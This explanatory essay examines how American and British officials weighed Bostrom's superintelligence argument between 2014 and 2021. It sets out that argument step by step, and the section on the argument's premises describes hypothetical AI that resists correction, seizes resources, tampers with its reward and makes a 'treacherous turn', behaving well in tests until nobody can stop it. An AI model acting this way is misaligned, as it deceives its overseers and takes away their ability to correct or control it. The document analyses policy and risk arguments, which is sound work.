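# Why officials deferred to AI practitioners over philosophers and futurists on superintelligence risk

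## The superintelligence argument and the people who disputed it

Superintelligence is machine intelligence that far exceeds human ability in nearly every cognitive task. Superintelligence risk is the possibility that such machines escape human control and cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. The idea dates from the 1960s, but it reached governments mainly after the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom set it out in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Over the next eight years, many AI practitioners (people who build AI systems or do technical research on them) told officials looking into the risk that it was remote or fanciful. Those pressing the warning were more often philosophers, physicists and entrepreneurs. Governments mostly sided with the practitioners. Whether that was sensible depends partly on what the argument claims, because judging its different steps takes different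 kinds of knowledge.

### Narrow, general and superintelligent AI

A narrow AI is built for a specific task, such as playing Go or recognising images. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) include domains new to the system in their definition of AGI, and they admit that a clean split between narrow and general AI is a simplification.

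Superintelligence lies further along the same scale. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as his later book, defined it as a general intelligence far superior to the best human minds "in every significant cognitive domain". A looser definition would include chess programs, since computers have long beaten people in narrow domains from arithmetic to chess, as the computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) pointed out in a lecture. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguished three levels on the scale. "AI" is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" is one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

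### The argument, premise by premise

The core of the superintelligence argument came from the statistician I. J. Good. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined engineers building a machine with as much latent intelligence as a small lizard, then spending many times more on one that matched a baby, and a little more still on one that matched a baby Newton. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical successor. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978.

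Good (1965) gave the idea its lasting form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, its successors could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion". The paper's tone was hopeful, if anything, and its abstract opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

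Bostrom's version keeps Good's step and adds others around it. It starts from the claim that machines can reach human-level intelligence. Chalmers defends this claim by arguing that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it (simulate its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour), and that an emulated brain would be a human-level AI. A sceptic has to reject at least one of these three premises, and philosophers have argued against each. The argument does not set a date. Chalmers allowed that human-level AI might take centuries and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades of 2010, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhere over one half.

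Then comes the move from human level to far above it. In the book, as Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, explains, Bostrom treats the speed of improvement as a fraction:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power, the numerator, is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance, the denominator, is how hard further improvement is. Optimisation power grows slowly while human developers supply it. Past a "crossover point", the system does most of the work of improving itself, so optimisation power grows as the system gets smarter. If optimisation power then rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, progress is steady. If it rises faster than that, progress slows.

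Much of the early technical scepticism was about this fraction. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher whom Brundage quotes, thought that research might one day meet a wall of exponentially growing complexity, which would mean that recalcitrance climbs steeply. He also said that nobody knew enough to offer more than informed guesses. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence of a strong link between the money spent on a technology and its later rate of progress, which weakens the assumption that more effort speeds up progress. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence is a name for having many good mental modules, so "there's no one place to improve it" and no single project could race ahead of the world. One example in the doubters' favour is chess, where programs took decades to get from the level of the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone, according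 to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), an overview by a charity evaluator. Bengio's wall, if it exists, would stop the argument at this step, whereas Hanson's and Grace's points are about how fast superintelligence would come and whether one system would dominate.

The next premise, which Bostrom (2012) calls the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*, is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A machine could have all of that skill and still lack whatever further faculty it takes to grasp moral facts, if there are any. This is his answer to the objection that a really intelligent machine would see that counting grains of sand is pointless,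 or that killing people is wrong. The thesis covers only which combinations are possible, not how likely each one is, though Bostrom thinks a machine that cares only about the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare.

Bostrom argues that even a machine whose goal is to calculate pi could be dangerous, because of what he calls instrumental convergence, an idea he developed from earlier work by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro. An agent can reach almost any goal more easily if it continues to exist, keeps its goals unchanged, thinks better, has better technology and controls more resources. So agents with very different goals have reason to seek the same things and to resist correction. Giving the agent a small goal may not remove the danger. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources to keep checking that it had made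 32, as long as doing so had no downside for it. Such an agent could harm humans without malice, because they might threaten its plan and are made of matter it could use.

Bostrom hedges this premise more than popular retellings do. The reasoning is less clear when an agent faces rivals of similar power. GiveWell also objected that the scenario needs a system that reasons about a very wide range of domains and chooses actions by estimating their consequences, and that people might build other kinds of powerful AI tools first. A badly designed machine might also do nothing worse than tamper with its own reward signal.

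The last step in the argument is that a machine with a flawed goal has reason to behave well while it is weak, since its makers would otherwise correct it, and to stop behaving well once nobody can resist it. Bostrom calls this the "treacherous turn". If this can happen, good behaviour in tests is poor evidence of good behaviour later, and the builders have to solve the problem of control before the machine exists. Good had seen this difficulty. He wrote that ultraintelligence would be the last invention humans need make, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, quotes that line as foreshadowing the later worry.

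No single profession has expertise in every part of the argument. People who build AI systems have some evidence about how hard those systems are to improve. Philosophers have long asked whether intelligence brings good values with it, and the question of whether gathering resources helps achieve nearly any goal is at least as much for economists as for programmers.

### Who made the argument

For most of the half century before 2014, people discussed the argument outside universities. Good was an eminent academic, but Chalmers observes that the 1965 article was largely unappreciated at the time, and that later discussion took place in internet forums, popular books and workshops run by the independent Singularity Institute. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the word "singularity" for the explosion, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised it. Chalmers suspected that the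 idea's "highly speculative flavor" had put academics off. *Can Intelligence Explode?*, by the AI researcher Hutter, describes how the idea moved slowly over decades from science fiction to popular science magazines and finally to "serious philosophers". Officials who associated the idea with fiction therefore had a basis for doing so, although an idea's origin doesn't affect whether its premises are true.

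Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's book, and the physicist Stephen Hawking also warned of the risk. Some AI researchers agreed. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of a leading AI textbook, expressed similar concerns and answered the sceptics in print. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, had argued in 2008 that superintelligent machines were a fit subject for scientific study. Some of the doubters, such as the economist Hanson, did not build AI. The split therefore never followed professional lines exactly, though the best-known advocates were easy to describe as people who had never built an AI system.

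It was hard to tell how many practitioners agreed with Russell. In January 2015 prominent machine-learning researchers signed an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". A document linked from the letter listed loss of control among many topics. GiveWell could not work out how far the signatories saw themselves as endorsing that item, so the letter is weak evidence of what the field believed.

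### Futurists and presentists

Seth Baum, a researcher on global catastrophic risk, called the two camps "futurists" and "presentists". He defined futurists as those who think attention should go to the potential for radically transformative long-term AI, and presentists as those who think it should go to existing and near-term AI.

Some futurists come to their view as AI researchers who want to build general intelligence for its own sake. Others come to it through ethics. They argue that if all lives count equally, future lives count too, and because there could be far more of them than present ones, even a small chance of an AI that changes the course of civilisation deserves attention. Baum thinks this long view explains why the camp attracts so many philosophers and cosmologists.

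In this account, presentism grew out of disappointment after early AI researchers wrongly predicted that human-level machines would arrive soon. Funding and interest fell in what the field calls an AI winter. Most researchers turned to narrow systems, and "mainstream" AI came to mean rejecting the original goal of human-level machines. Talk of superintelligence threatened the respectability that the field had slowly regained. Other presentists were concerned about harm to people now. Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in 2016 that fear of the singularity distracted from the discrimination that machine-learning systems were already causing.

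Baum calls the division a generalisation, and some experts support both claims. Both claims are about where attention should go. Someone could accept every premise of Bostrom's argument and still think a government should spend its time on biased software. A witness who urges officials to look at near-term problems has therefore not given them a reason to think the long-term danger isn't real. Baum also counts people in both camps as AI experts, but elsewhere opponents often used "futurist" as a label that implied the person was not an expert.

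### Boundary work

Sociologists call that sort of labelling "boundary-work". Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, used the term for the way scientists attribute selected characteristics to science to mark some other activity as outside it. Gieryn noticed that philosophers had failed to agree on what separates science from everything else, while scientists, editors and funders drew the line every day. The line helps to settle who has authority, and scientists draw it differently depending on the rival.

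One of Gieryn's cases is John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist who campaigned for public support of science. He described science as empirical and useful when arguing against the clergy, but as theoretical and pure when arguing against engineers and mechanics, who had plenty of useful results of their own. From 1866 to 1882 he also advised the Board of Trade on lighting Britain's lighthouses and pressed for more fundamental research. The Board's engineering advisers were content with existing knowledge, and the Board took their advice. Gieryn quotes a historian's explanation that practical men who had built towers against the sea "had a strong emotional case against speculative men of ideas". Tyndall resigned in protest.

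The resemblance to the AI dispute is close, but it cannot show who was right. In another of Gieryn's cases, Edinburgh anatomists protected their standing by shutting out the phrenologists, who claimed to read character from bumps on the skull. Phrenology was wrong even though the anatomists had professional motives for rejecting it. Advocates of the superintelligence argument also drew boundaries. In the Singularity Institute paper *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) dismissed the "robot rebellion" as science fiction and offered "rational analyses of AI risks, not storytelling".

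### What counts as deferring

Strictly, deference means accepting a conclusion because of who holds it, without judging the argument oneself. When people talk about governments, they use the word for three different acts, which are inviting someone to give evidence, citing that person in a report, and adopting that person's conclusion. A committee might question a philosopher for an hour and quote her respectfully, then reach the same conclusion as the engineers. Counting witnesses or footnotes therefore shows who had access to the committee, but not who influenced its conclusions.

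Adopting a conclusion does not prove deference either, since officials may have weighed the argument and found it weak, or wanted that answer before they asked. Baum notes that political leaders and the public tend to favour near-term issues anyway, so presentist researchers found a receptive audience in policy circles. The reasons officials gave are the best evidence of whether they deferred. Officials who set the risk aside because "most experts" did so were deferring, while those who explained which premise fails were judging for themselves, whether well or badly.

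### Timeline, 2014 to 2023

- **July to September 2014:** *Superintelligence* comes out in Britain and then in the United States, on the dates that Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, gives. Musk voices alarm about AI on Twitter in August.
- **January 2015:** Researchers sign the open letter on robust and beneficial AI. Musk gives $10 million for research on keeping AI safe.
- **2016:** The White House holds a series of public events on AI and publishes a report in October.
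- **January 2017:** JASON, a group of scientists who advise the Pentagon, reports on AI and general AI.
- **April 2018:** A House of Lords committee publishes its inquiry into AI.
- **April 2019:** The European Commission's expert group on AI issues its ethics guidelines.
- **September 2021:** The British government states in its National AI Strategy that it takes the long-term risk of "non-aligned" general AI seriously.
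- **May 2023:** Bengio, fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of leading AI companies sign a one-sentence statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
- **November 2023:** Governments meet at Bletchley Park in England and sign a declaration that acknowledges the potential for catastrophic harm from the most advanced AI.

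## American reports: the White House and the Pentagon's advisers, 2016 to 2017

The Obama administration answered the superintelligence argument in about a page of a much longer report on AI. The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, released *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* on 12 October 2016, with a covering letter from John Holdren, the president's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the US chief technology officer. The Council's subcommittee on machine learning and AI prepared the text, and its Committee on Technology approved it. Ed Felten of Princeton University co-chaired the subcommittee while serving as Smith's deputy. Most of the report covers subjects such as self-driving cars, drones, jobs, biased software and research funding.

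### "At least decades"

The committee's main claim about general AI was that it was at least decades away, which it wrote was also the "consensus of the private-sector expert community." It saw "a broad chasm" between the narrow systems of 2016 and general AI. Researchers had tried for decades to reach general AI by extending narrow systems, with little success, and each new application still seemed to need its own methods. In their letter, Holdren and Smith were more specific. They thought human-level machines "very unlikely" within 20 years, that is, before late 2036.

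"Private-sector" is an odd term here, since much of the field was academic. The committee probably meant experts outside government, because elsewhere it used the same phrase for the universities and associations that co-hosted its workshops. It named none of these experts and cited no survey as evidence of the consensus. In a footnote it gave the range of expert opinion as 2030 to "centuries from now", again without a source. In 2016 the year 2030 was only 14 years away, so some experts evidently disagreed with both the consensus and the letter. The committee may have had good reason to treat them as outliers, but a government deciding whether to prepare for a catastrophe needs to know how large that minority is, and the committee didn't say.

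In the rest of the footnote, the committee warns against optimism about AI. It cites the AI pioneer Herbert Simon's failed forecast about chess and cautions readers not to infer broad ability from success at one task. The history supports that caution. But a few paragraphs earlier, the committee had described how experts underestimated progress after about 2010. On one popular image-recognition test, the best error rate fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, below the human rate of 5 percent. The committee did not mention the experts' surprise when it discussed general AI.

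The committee gave some reasons of its own on timing and took the rest on trust. It said less about what would happen after general AI arrived. It described Good's intelligence explosion accurately enough, then remarked in another footnote that it was far from certain that such growth was likely or even possible, since machine intelligence might keep rising gradually after it passed the human level. This left open the question about recalcitrance in Bostrom's fraction. The committee did not discuss the premises about goals at all. It said that superintelligent machines might escape human understanding and control, but did not explain why anyone expects a machine to resist correction. It's impossible to tell whether the committee found that step weak or never considered it.

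The committee wrote that the fears had "long been the subject of science fiction stories" and that "some influential industry leaders" had recently drawn attention to them, while it credited the more hopeful view to "many researchers". This is a mild case of what Gieryn called boundary work, and the sorting was inaccurate, since AI researchers such as Russell and Legg took the risk seriously. As the committee stated it, the hopeful view is that people will develop intelligent helpers and teammates "designed to operate safely and ethically". Bostrom wanted that too, but he argues that the designers may fail, and a description of what they hope to build is not evidence that they will succeed.

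### Workshops, comments and citations

The report presented the argument Bostrom was known for as something that "some predict", and did not cite his book. The committee cited him only as co-author, with Vincent Müller, of a survey of AI researchers, which it used in a later chapter on monitoring progress. By the committee's summary, half of the respondents thought human-level AI was at least 50 percent likely by 2040, which is hard to reconcile with a consensus of "at least decades". The committee called the predictions highly uncertain, but it thought such surveys were useful and wanted more of them.

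Similarly, the committee cited Russell's textbook for its classification of AI systems but did not mention his warnings. It also listed a 2015 conference as one of several occasions when AI experts had tried to predict where their field was going. The Future of Life Institute, a group founded to support research on safeguarding humanity's future, organised the conference, which appears in the footnote as "AI Safety Conference in Puerto Rico".

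The White House science office gathered evidence at five public workshops in the spring and summer of 2016, four of them held with universities.

| Workshop | Date and place | Co-hosts outside government |
|---|---|---|
| AI, Law, and Governance | 24 May, Seattle | University of Washington |
| AI for Social Good | 7 June, Washington DC | Association for the Advancement of AI; Computing Community Consortium |
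| Future of AI | 23 June, Palo Alto | Stanford University |
| AI Technology, Safety, and Control | 28 June, Pittsburgh | Carnegie Mellon University |
| Social and Economic Impacts of AI | 7 July, New York | New York University |

More than 2,000 people attended in person. A public request for comments drew 161 responses, which the White House published in September. According to the National Science and Technology Council, the commenters generally agreed that broad regulation of AI research would be unwise for now. The Council did not summarise their views on superintelligence, so the number of responses is evidence only that the process was open.

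Officials asked the researchers they met how a government could recognise that general AI was approaching, and got three kinds of answer. Some researchers would look for a single system that could handle broader and less structured tasks, such as a robot as good as a person at all routine housecleaning. Others would look for one method that replaced several. A third group named specific technical hurdles, especially transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned on one task to another. The committee's example was a model that learns to translate English into Spanish and can then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian. A single language model can now do all of these, so AI reached at least one of the milestones well within Holdren and Smith's 20 years.

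Part of the worry about superintelligence also reached officials through practitioners. Dario Amodei, a researcher who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, spoke at the Pittsburgh workshop. He was the first author of a new paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and the committee quoted its list of problems at length. In these problems, an imaginary cleaning robot might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster, or switch off its own vision if its reward depends on seeing no mess. Both are small versions of the problem Bostrom described, in which a machine pursues the goal it was given at the expense of what its makers meant. The committee took these examples seriously and did not associate them with science fiction. That might be because they came from an engineer, or because small accidents are easier to believe in than human extinction.

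### Would the policy have been the same?

The committee's second reason for setting superintelligence aside seems not to depend on anyone's authority. It wrote that in the near to medium term the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" whether or not the fears were justified. It argued that the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to tackle the security, privacy and safety problems already visible, while also investing in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. Long-term concerns should therefore have "little impact on current policy".

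If the same policy is best whether or not the fears are justified, a government can choose it without estimating how likely they are to be justified or settling the dispute between Bostrom and his critics. This reasoning is valid, but it applies only if the best policy really was the same in both cases.

Much of the 2016 agenda would also have suited a government that expected superintelligence. Such a government would want technically skilled officials, regular monitoring of AI progress at home and abroad, better ways to verify what a system will do, and a mature field of safety engineering. The committee recommended all of these for ordinary reasons.

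The argument gets into difficulty when preparation takes a long time. If general AI arrives in year T, and learning to control it takes L years, then

latest safe starting date = T − L

The committee did not estimate L, but it reported researchers' remark that major advances in computer science had taken 15 years or more to get from the laboratory to industrial maturity. If L is 15 years, work would have to start by 2025 for a machine arriving in 2040. For a machine arriving in 2030, the earliest date in the committee's footnote, work would have had to start by 2015, the year before the report. Fifteen years is only a rough stand-in, because nobody knew how hard control would be. But with any figure of that size, the right near-term policy depends on when general AI will arrive. The committee had taken its view of that largely from experts, so its second ground depends partly on its first.

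Waiting for a warning sign helps only if it comes at least L years ahead. The committee wanted officials to watch for milestones and industry to tell them when one was close. It also noted that monitoring would get harder if competition made commercial laboratories more secretive.

The committee's policy did include research in the meantime on managing long-term challenges. The federal government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, but the committee did not say what share of that, or of future budgets, should go to controlling very capable systems. The probability of the danger matters again when deciding how much to spend, because a one percent chance of catastrophe justifies less spending than a 30 percent chance.

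The two cases differ most clearly over the speed of AI research. The committee favoured more federal money for AI and quoted Jason Furman, chairman of the president's Council of Economic Advisers, whose biggest worry about AI was "that we do not have enough of [it]". That view is sensible if the fears are unjustified, but if they are justified, faster progress brings T closer without shortening L, unless enough of the extra money goes into control.

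Experience with present risks also may not fully carry over to superintelligence. Andrew Moore, Carnegie Mellon's dean of computer science, argued in Pittsburgh that the best protection against unintended outcomes from opaque systems was to list the bad things that could happen and test for each one. This is good advice for a photo-captioning program, but it would fail against the machine in Bostrom's treacherous turn, which behaves well in tests because it is still weak. Still, nobody in 2016 had a dangerous general system to study, so work on the failures of existing systems was the most practical research available.

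### Obama's interview

*Wired* published an interview with Barack Obama on the day the report came out. Obama was guest-editing the November issue and, according to MIT News, had chosen Joi Ito, director of the MIT Media Lab, to discuss AI with him. Obama said his impression from talking to his "top science advisers" was that general AI was still a reasonably long way off. This is deference in the strict sense, because the only reason he gave was that his advisers had told him so. The advisers were not necessarily AI practitioners. Felten was a computer scientist, but Holdren had trained as a physicist.

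Scott Dadich, the magazine's editor, then said that people like Musk and Bostrom were concerned that AI could outpace our ability to understand it, and asked how to protect humanity. Obama began with "the more immediate concern", which was specialised AI in the wrong hands. He said a program that could master Go might soon be able to maximize profits on the New York Stock Exchange, and whoever had it first could bring the market down. Another program might be designed only to penetrate the nuclear codes and launch missiles. He had told his national security team not to "worry as much yet about machines taking over the world" and to worry about hostile actors breaking into systems, which he saw as an extension of existing cybersecurity work. The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre in Oxford, posted the exchange on its website.

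Obama was talking about priorities, and his "yet" left the long-term question open. His missile example is quite close to Bostrom's argument. He imagined an effective, self-teaching program with one narrow goal, and he saw that it could be disastrous without anything like human motives. But in his example, a person gives the program the harmful goal on purpose.

Ito generally agreed with Obama, but added that a few people saw a fairly high chance of general AI within ten years. He thought it would take "a dozen or two different breakthroughs", which people could watch for. Obama joked that somebody should stay close to the power cord and yank it out of the wall when they saw the moment coming. The joke assumes that people would see the danger coming and that the machine would be unable to stop them, and Bostrom disputed both assumptions.

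Obama chose to have this conversation with Ito, who ran a laboratory but was not a machine-learning researcher. Ito told MIT News that AI was "no longer just a computer science issue" and described the Media Lab as connecting computer scientists with social scientists, lawyers and philosophers. He said that Obama understood this. The administration was open to people from outside computer science, at least on AI's effects on society, but Obama relied on his science advisers for estimates of when general AI would arrive.

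### The JASON study

The Pentagon's advisers, an independent group of scientists called JASON, were blunter. JASON advises the US government, often on secret matters. The Defense Department's research office sponsored its study *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence*, which came out in January 2017. JASON noted that AI is usually defined loosely as intelligence exhibited by machines. Its working definition was whatever research is done by computer scientists who identify with certain academic subfields, including computer vision, language processing, robotics, and search and planning.

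This definition is useful to a department deciding whom to fund, but using it to decide who can judge the dangers of AI would be circular, because it assigns AI to computer scientists before anyone has examined an argument. JASON did count general AI as a research area within AI, though a small one by number of researchers and funding. It wrote that the area's visibility "among futurists, science fiction writers, and the public" was out of proportion to its size or success. It thought the Pentagon should spend only modestly on general AI, and that using AI to augment human abilities was much more promising.

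In its verdict on the risk, JASON reported what it took to be the opinion of most computer scientists, that the claimed existential threats "seem at best uninformed". According to Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*, a news article from the same month, JASON gave Musk's description of AI as "our biggest existential threat" as an example of public suspicion that was not always based on fact. It argued that such fears came from "dire predictions" about general AI and did not match the directions in which AI research was advancing fastest. ITPro's *US scientists rule out AI as a threat to humanity* reported that JASON saw "no present signs" in general AI of a revolution like the one under way in the rest of the field.

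These are reasons to think that general AI was not close, but they don't address whether it would be dangerous once built, which is what "existential" refers to. The number of people who call themselves general AI researchers is informative about timing only if general AI will come from them, and it could also come from the mainstream methods that were advancing quickly. JASON had just reported that the "broad and unforeseen successes" of one of those methods, multi-layer neural networks, had jolted the whole field since 2010, as summarised in Secrecy News' *Artificial Intelligence "Jolted" by Success* (2017).

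JASON also understood general AI differently from Bostrom. It distinguished the autonomy of a weapon that follows complex rules in response to complex sensor readings from the autonomy of a person, who has free will and sets goals. Existing weapons, JASON wrote, were "not even a small step" towards the second kind, which it identified with general AI. This was a useful correction to talk of killer robots, but it misses Bostrom's argument. That argument doesn't require a machine to have free will or choose its own goals, and the pi-calculating machine in his example has exactly the goal its makers gave it.

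The study's technical findings were less reassuring than its remarks about Musk. According to Secrecy News, JASON called deep neural networks "almost unknowably intricate" and warned that they could fail in ways that people had little intuition about and engineers had even less established practice for handling. The usual methods of validating software might not work on them at all, which JASON saw as a potential roadblock to using AI in lethal systems. Someone worried about superintelligence could have cited the same passage as evidence that engineers did not know how to verify what these networks would do.

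It is unclear how many of the JASON members who wrote the study had worked in AI. JASON grew out of a summer programme that physicists launched in 1958, and Russell Hemley, who led it at the time of the study, specialised in materials under high pressure. But William Press, who chaired it in the 1990s, had served on the Stanford University panel whose 2016 study of AI the White House committee cited. JASON's knowledge of the subject came at least partly from briefings, which it described as all unclassified and "largely from the academic community". It had heard nothing about the Pentagon's own development programmes. If JASON's members were mostly outsiders to AI, then Pentagon officials who accepted the verdict were trusting eminent scientists who were trusting computer scientists. Many such scientists would be good at judging an argument from another field, but on this question JASON reported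 what most computer scientists thought and added reasons that applied only to timing.

It is hard to say how much the study influenced the Pentagon. The department told Motherboard that it read and carefully considered all of JASON's reports. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists, who first reported on the study, said that such reports were purely advisory but often influential, and gave officials a "reality check". Max Tegmark, the cosmologist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, was a leading advocate of the warning about superintelligence, but he agreed with JASON on the question its evidence could settle, that existential threats were unlikely in the near term. He thought autonomous weapons were the urgent issue.

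### From "decades" to "many decades"

A briefing for Congress was still relying on the White House committee's sentence about timing in 2019. Members of Congress use the Congressional Research Service for neutral background, and the November 2019 version of its *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* states that "experts generally agree" that general AI is "many decades" away. The only source it cites for this is pages 7 to 9 of the White House report.

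The Service's version of the claim was stronger than the committee's. It changed "at least decades" to "many decades" and the "private-sector expert community" to "experts". It also left out the committee's range of expert dates, which begins in 2030 and appears on the pages the Service cited. When the briefing came out in 2019, the earliest of those dates was 11 years away, and three years of AI research had passed since the committee's report. The briefing's footnote cites only that 2016 report, which itself cited no survey for the consensus, though a member of Congress would reasonably have assumed that the Service had checked what experts thought in 2019.

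Other officials had meanwhile received a different answer. In 2017 Gregory Allen and Taniel Chan wrote a study for the director of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, the research unit of the US intelligence agencies. The Washington Times (2017) quoted their view that "speculative but plausible hypotheses" made general AI, and superintelligence especially, "a potentially existential threat to humanity". One sentence in a 132-page study does not amount to government policy, but it shows that American officials had an alternative to the dismissive answer. The Congressional Research Service also cited the study, for the observation that a program able to recognise cats in YouTube videos could be trained to spot terrorist activity in drone footage.

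## British inquiries: what each kind of witness was asked, 2014 to 2021

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published *Robotics and artificial intelligence* on 12 October 2016, the same day the White House released its report. The American committee never named the experts behind its "consensus", but Parliament publishes transcripts of its hearings, so anyone can check who spoke to politicians about superintelligence, what the politicians asked them and which answers they used.

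In November 2014, a few months after Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out, the British government's chief scientific adviser, Mark Walport, published his first annual report, on innovation and risk. The expert chapters he published with it included one on existential risk from emerging technologies, AI among them, by Nick Beckstead and Toby Ord, two philosophers at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. The chapter did not commit ministers to anything, but Walport evidently thought that philosophers had something to tell the government about the subject.

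### The engineers and the "Terminator" question

The MPs began their inquiry in March 2016, after the government failed to produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. They received 67 written submissions and questioned 12 people. The first four appeared on 24 May, and the transcript is in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016). Nick Jennings, a computer scientist, spoke for the Royal Society's working group on machine learning. Stephen Muggleton of Imperial College represented the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the largest society of AI researchers. Rob Buckingham ran a robotics centre at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, and Philip Nelson chaired Research Councils UK, the umbrella body for public research funders.

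Nicola Blackwood, who chaired the committee, opened with Elon Musk's remark that developing AI was like "summoning the demon". She contrasted it with the view that general AI was still decades away, although general AI could be both distant and dangerous, and asked Jennings where the field stood. He replied that narrow AI was already in every smartphone, but that general AI, "much like you see in the movies", was "an extremely long way away".

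Loss of control came up properly only when Graham Stringer, a Labour MP, apologised for asking "the 'Terminator' question". In that film, a weapons system becomes self-aware and turns on people. Stringer asked whether AI might get out of control in the same way, even in the middle distance, and if not, why not. Buckingham accepted that life would change enormously over a very long time, but thought the "sci-fi route" distracted from jobs and growth. Muggleton agreed with him that "Terminator" was a very long way off. Jennings said no one in the room would be troubled by it in their lifetime, because the leap from existing technology was so difficult and "we just do not know how to do it".

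These answers were about timing. Stringer tried twice more, and Nelson first told him that the future was notoriously hard to predict. When Stringer observed that Nelson was not ruling it out, Nelson said that if people used the technology well and regulated it properly, "those scenarios are headed off right away". Like Obama's joke about the power cord, this answer assumes people would still be in control.

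The film made the question easier to dismiss. Unlike Skynet, Bostrom's machine could be dangerous without being self-aware or hostile. Nobody at the hearing described Bostrom's machine to the four witnesses, so the transcript records what they thought of Skynet but not what they would have said about his machine.

A few minutes earlier they had been much less reassuring on a question within their expertise. Jim Dowd, another Labour MP, asked how anyone could be sure that a system that learns and adapts was learning what its makers intended. Jennings said that engineers could prove certain safety properties of fixed software if they were willing to invest in the tools, but that for adaptive systems this was something "we do not really know how to do" in general. Nelson called it a fundamental problem in science. Their admission, like JASON's later warning about neural networks, gives some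 support to the superintelligence argument, but no one made the connection when Stringer asked his question shortly afterwards.

### What MPs asked Cotton-Barratt

Blackwood ended the engineers' session by drawing everyone back from "the apocalyptic abyss". The next witnesses were Owen Cotton-Barratt, a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Richard Moyes of Article 36, a group that campaigns on weapons. Blackwood asked again how close general-purpose machines were.

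Cotton-Barratt answered by citing surveys of people who work on AI. He said the average expert gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10 percent chance of arriving in the 2020s. He thought these figures might be optimistic, since people who go into AI probably expect it to succeed. Even so, he said, they understood the technology better than anyone outside the field, and "we should take their judgment seriously".

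The witness from Bostrom's institute was the one who openly deferred to practitioners, and the estimate he passed on was much nearer than "an extremely long way away". A 40-year-old in the room would have been between 64 and 74 at the dates he gave. Jennings's remark about lifetimes is compatible with that estimate only if human-level AI arrives and causes no trouble, or if the surveyed experts were much too optimistic. No MP asked about the discrepancy. Blackwood instead asked Moyes about the 10 percent figure and Hawking's remark that AI could be the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity. Moyes said that he had "no idea" about the future of general intelligence because it was not his area.

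When Blackwood asked whether there was enough serious research on ethics, Cotton-Barratt's main argument was that human-level AI deserved attention even if it was decades away, if it was going to transform society. He said it might turn out very well, very badly or somewhere in between. She then asked what the immediate questions were for legislators. He said it was too early for them to settle the long-term ones, but that rules written now should still work if systems became radically more capable. In a note on his evidence, the Future of Humanity Institute described this as a warning against policies that implicitly assume a clear upper limit on AI's future capabilities.

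His most useful answer was about research into checking what learning systems do. Blackwood asked whether there was so little of it because it was too early or because too few people were working on it. The witness said it was mostly the latter, but he also gave the best objection to his own position, which was that for most technologies it would be too early, since research gets easier once there is something built to study. He made an exception for AI only because its effects could be so extreme. This question is central to the disagreement between the two camps, because someone can accept that superintelligence would be dangerous and still think that work on controlling it will be mostly wasted until something like it exists. Jennings and Muggleton were well qualified to say how much anyone could learn in advance, but their session was over.

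Chris Green, a Conservative MP, brought up "value alignment", meaning some match between a system's actions and human moral codes. Cotton-Barratt explained that people still need systems to act in human interests once the systems are too powerful for people to understand and monitor everything they do. He said researchers were still only drawing up agendas. At the end of the hearing he added that alignment might be easy or hard, that reasonable people held each view, and that the government should not assume it was easy.

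Most of the 29 questions to Cotton-Barratt and Moyes were about weapons, opaque algorithms, surveillance and patient records. On patient records, Cotton-Barratt said he did not know enough to recommend who should write the rules. The MPs treated him as a general adviser on AI ethics, and no one asked why a capable machine might resist correction or how likely a catastrophe was. He did not press those points either. He never mentioned human extinction, and his evidence was much less alarming than Bostrom's book.

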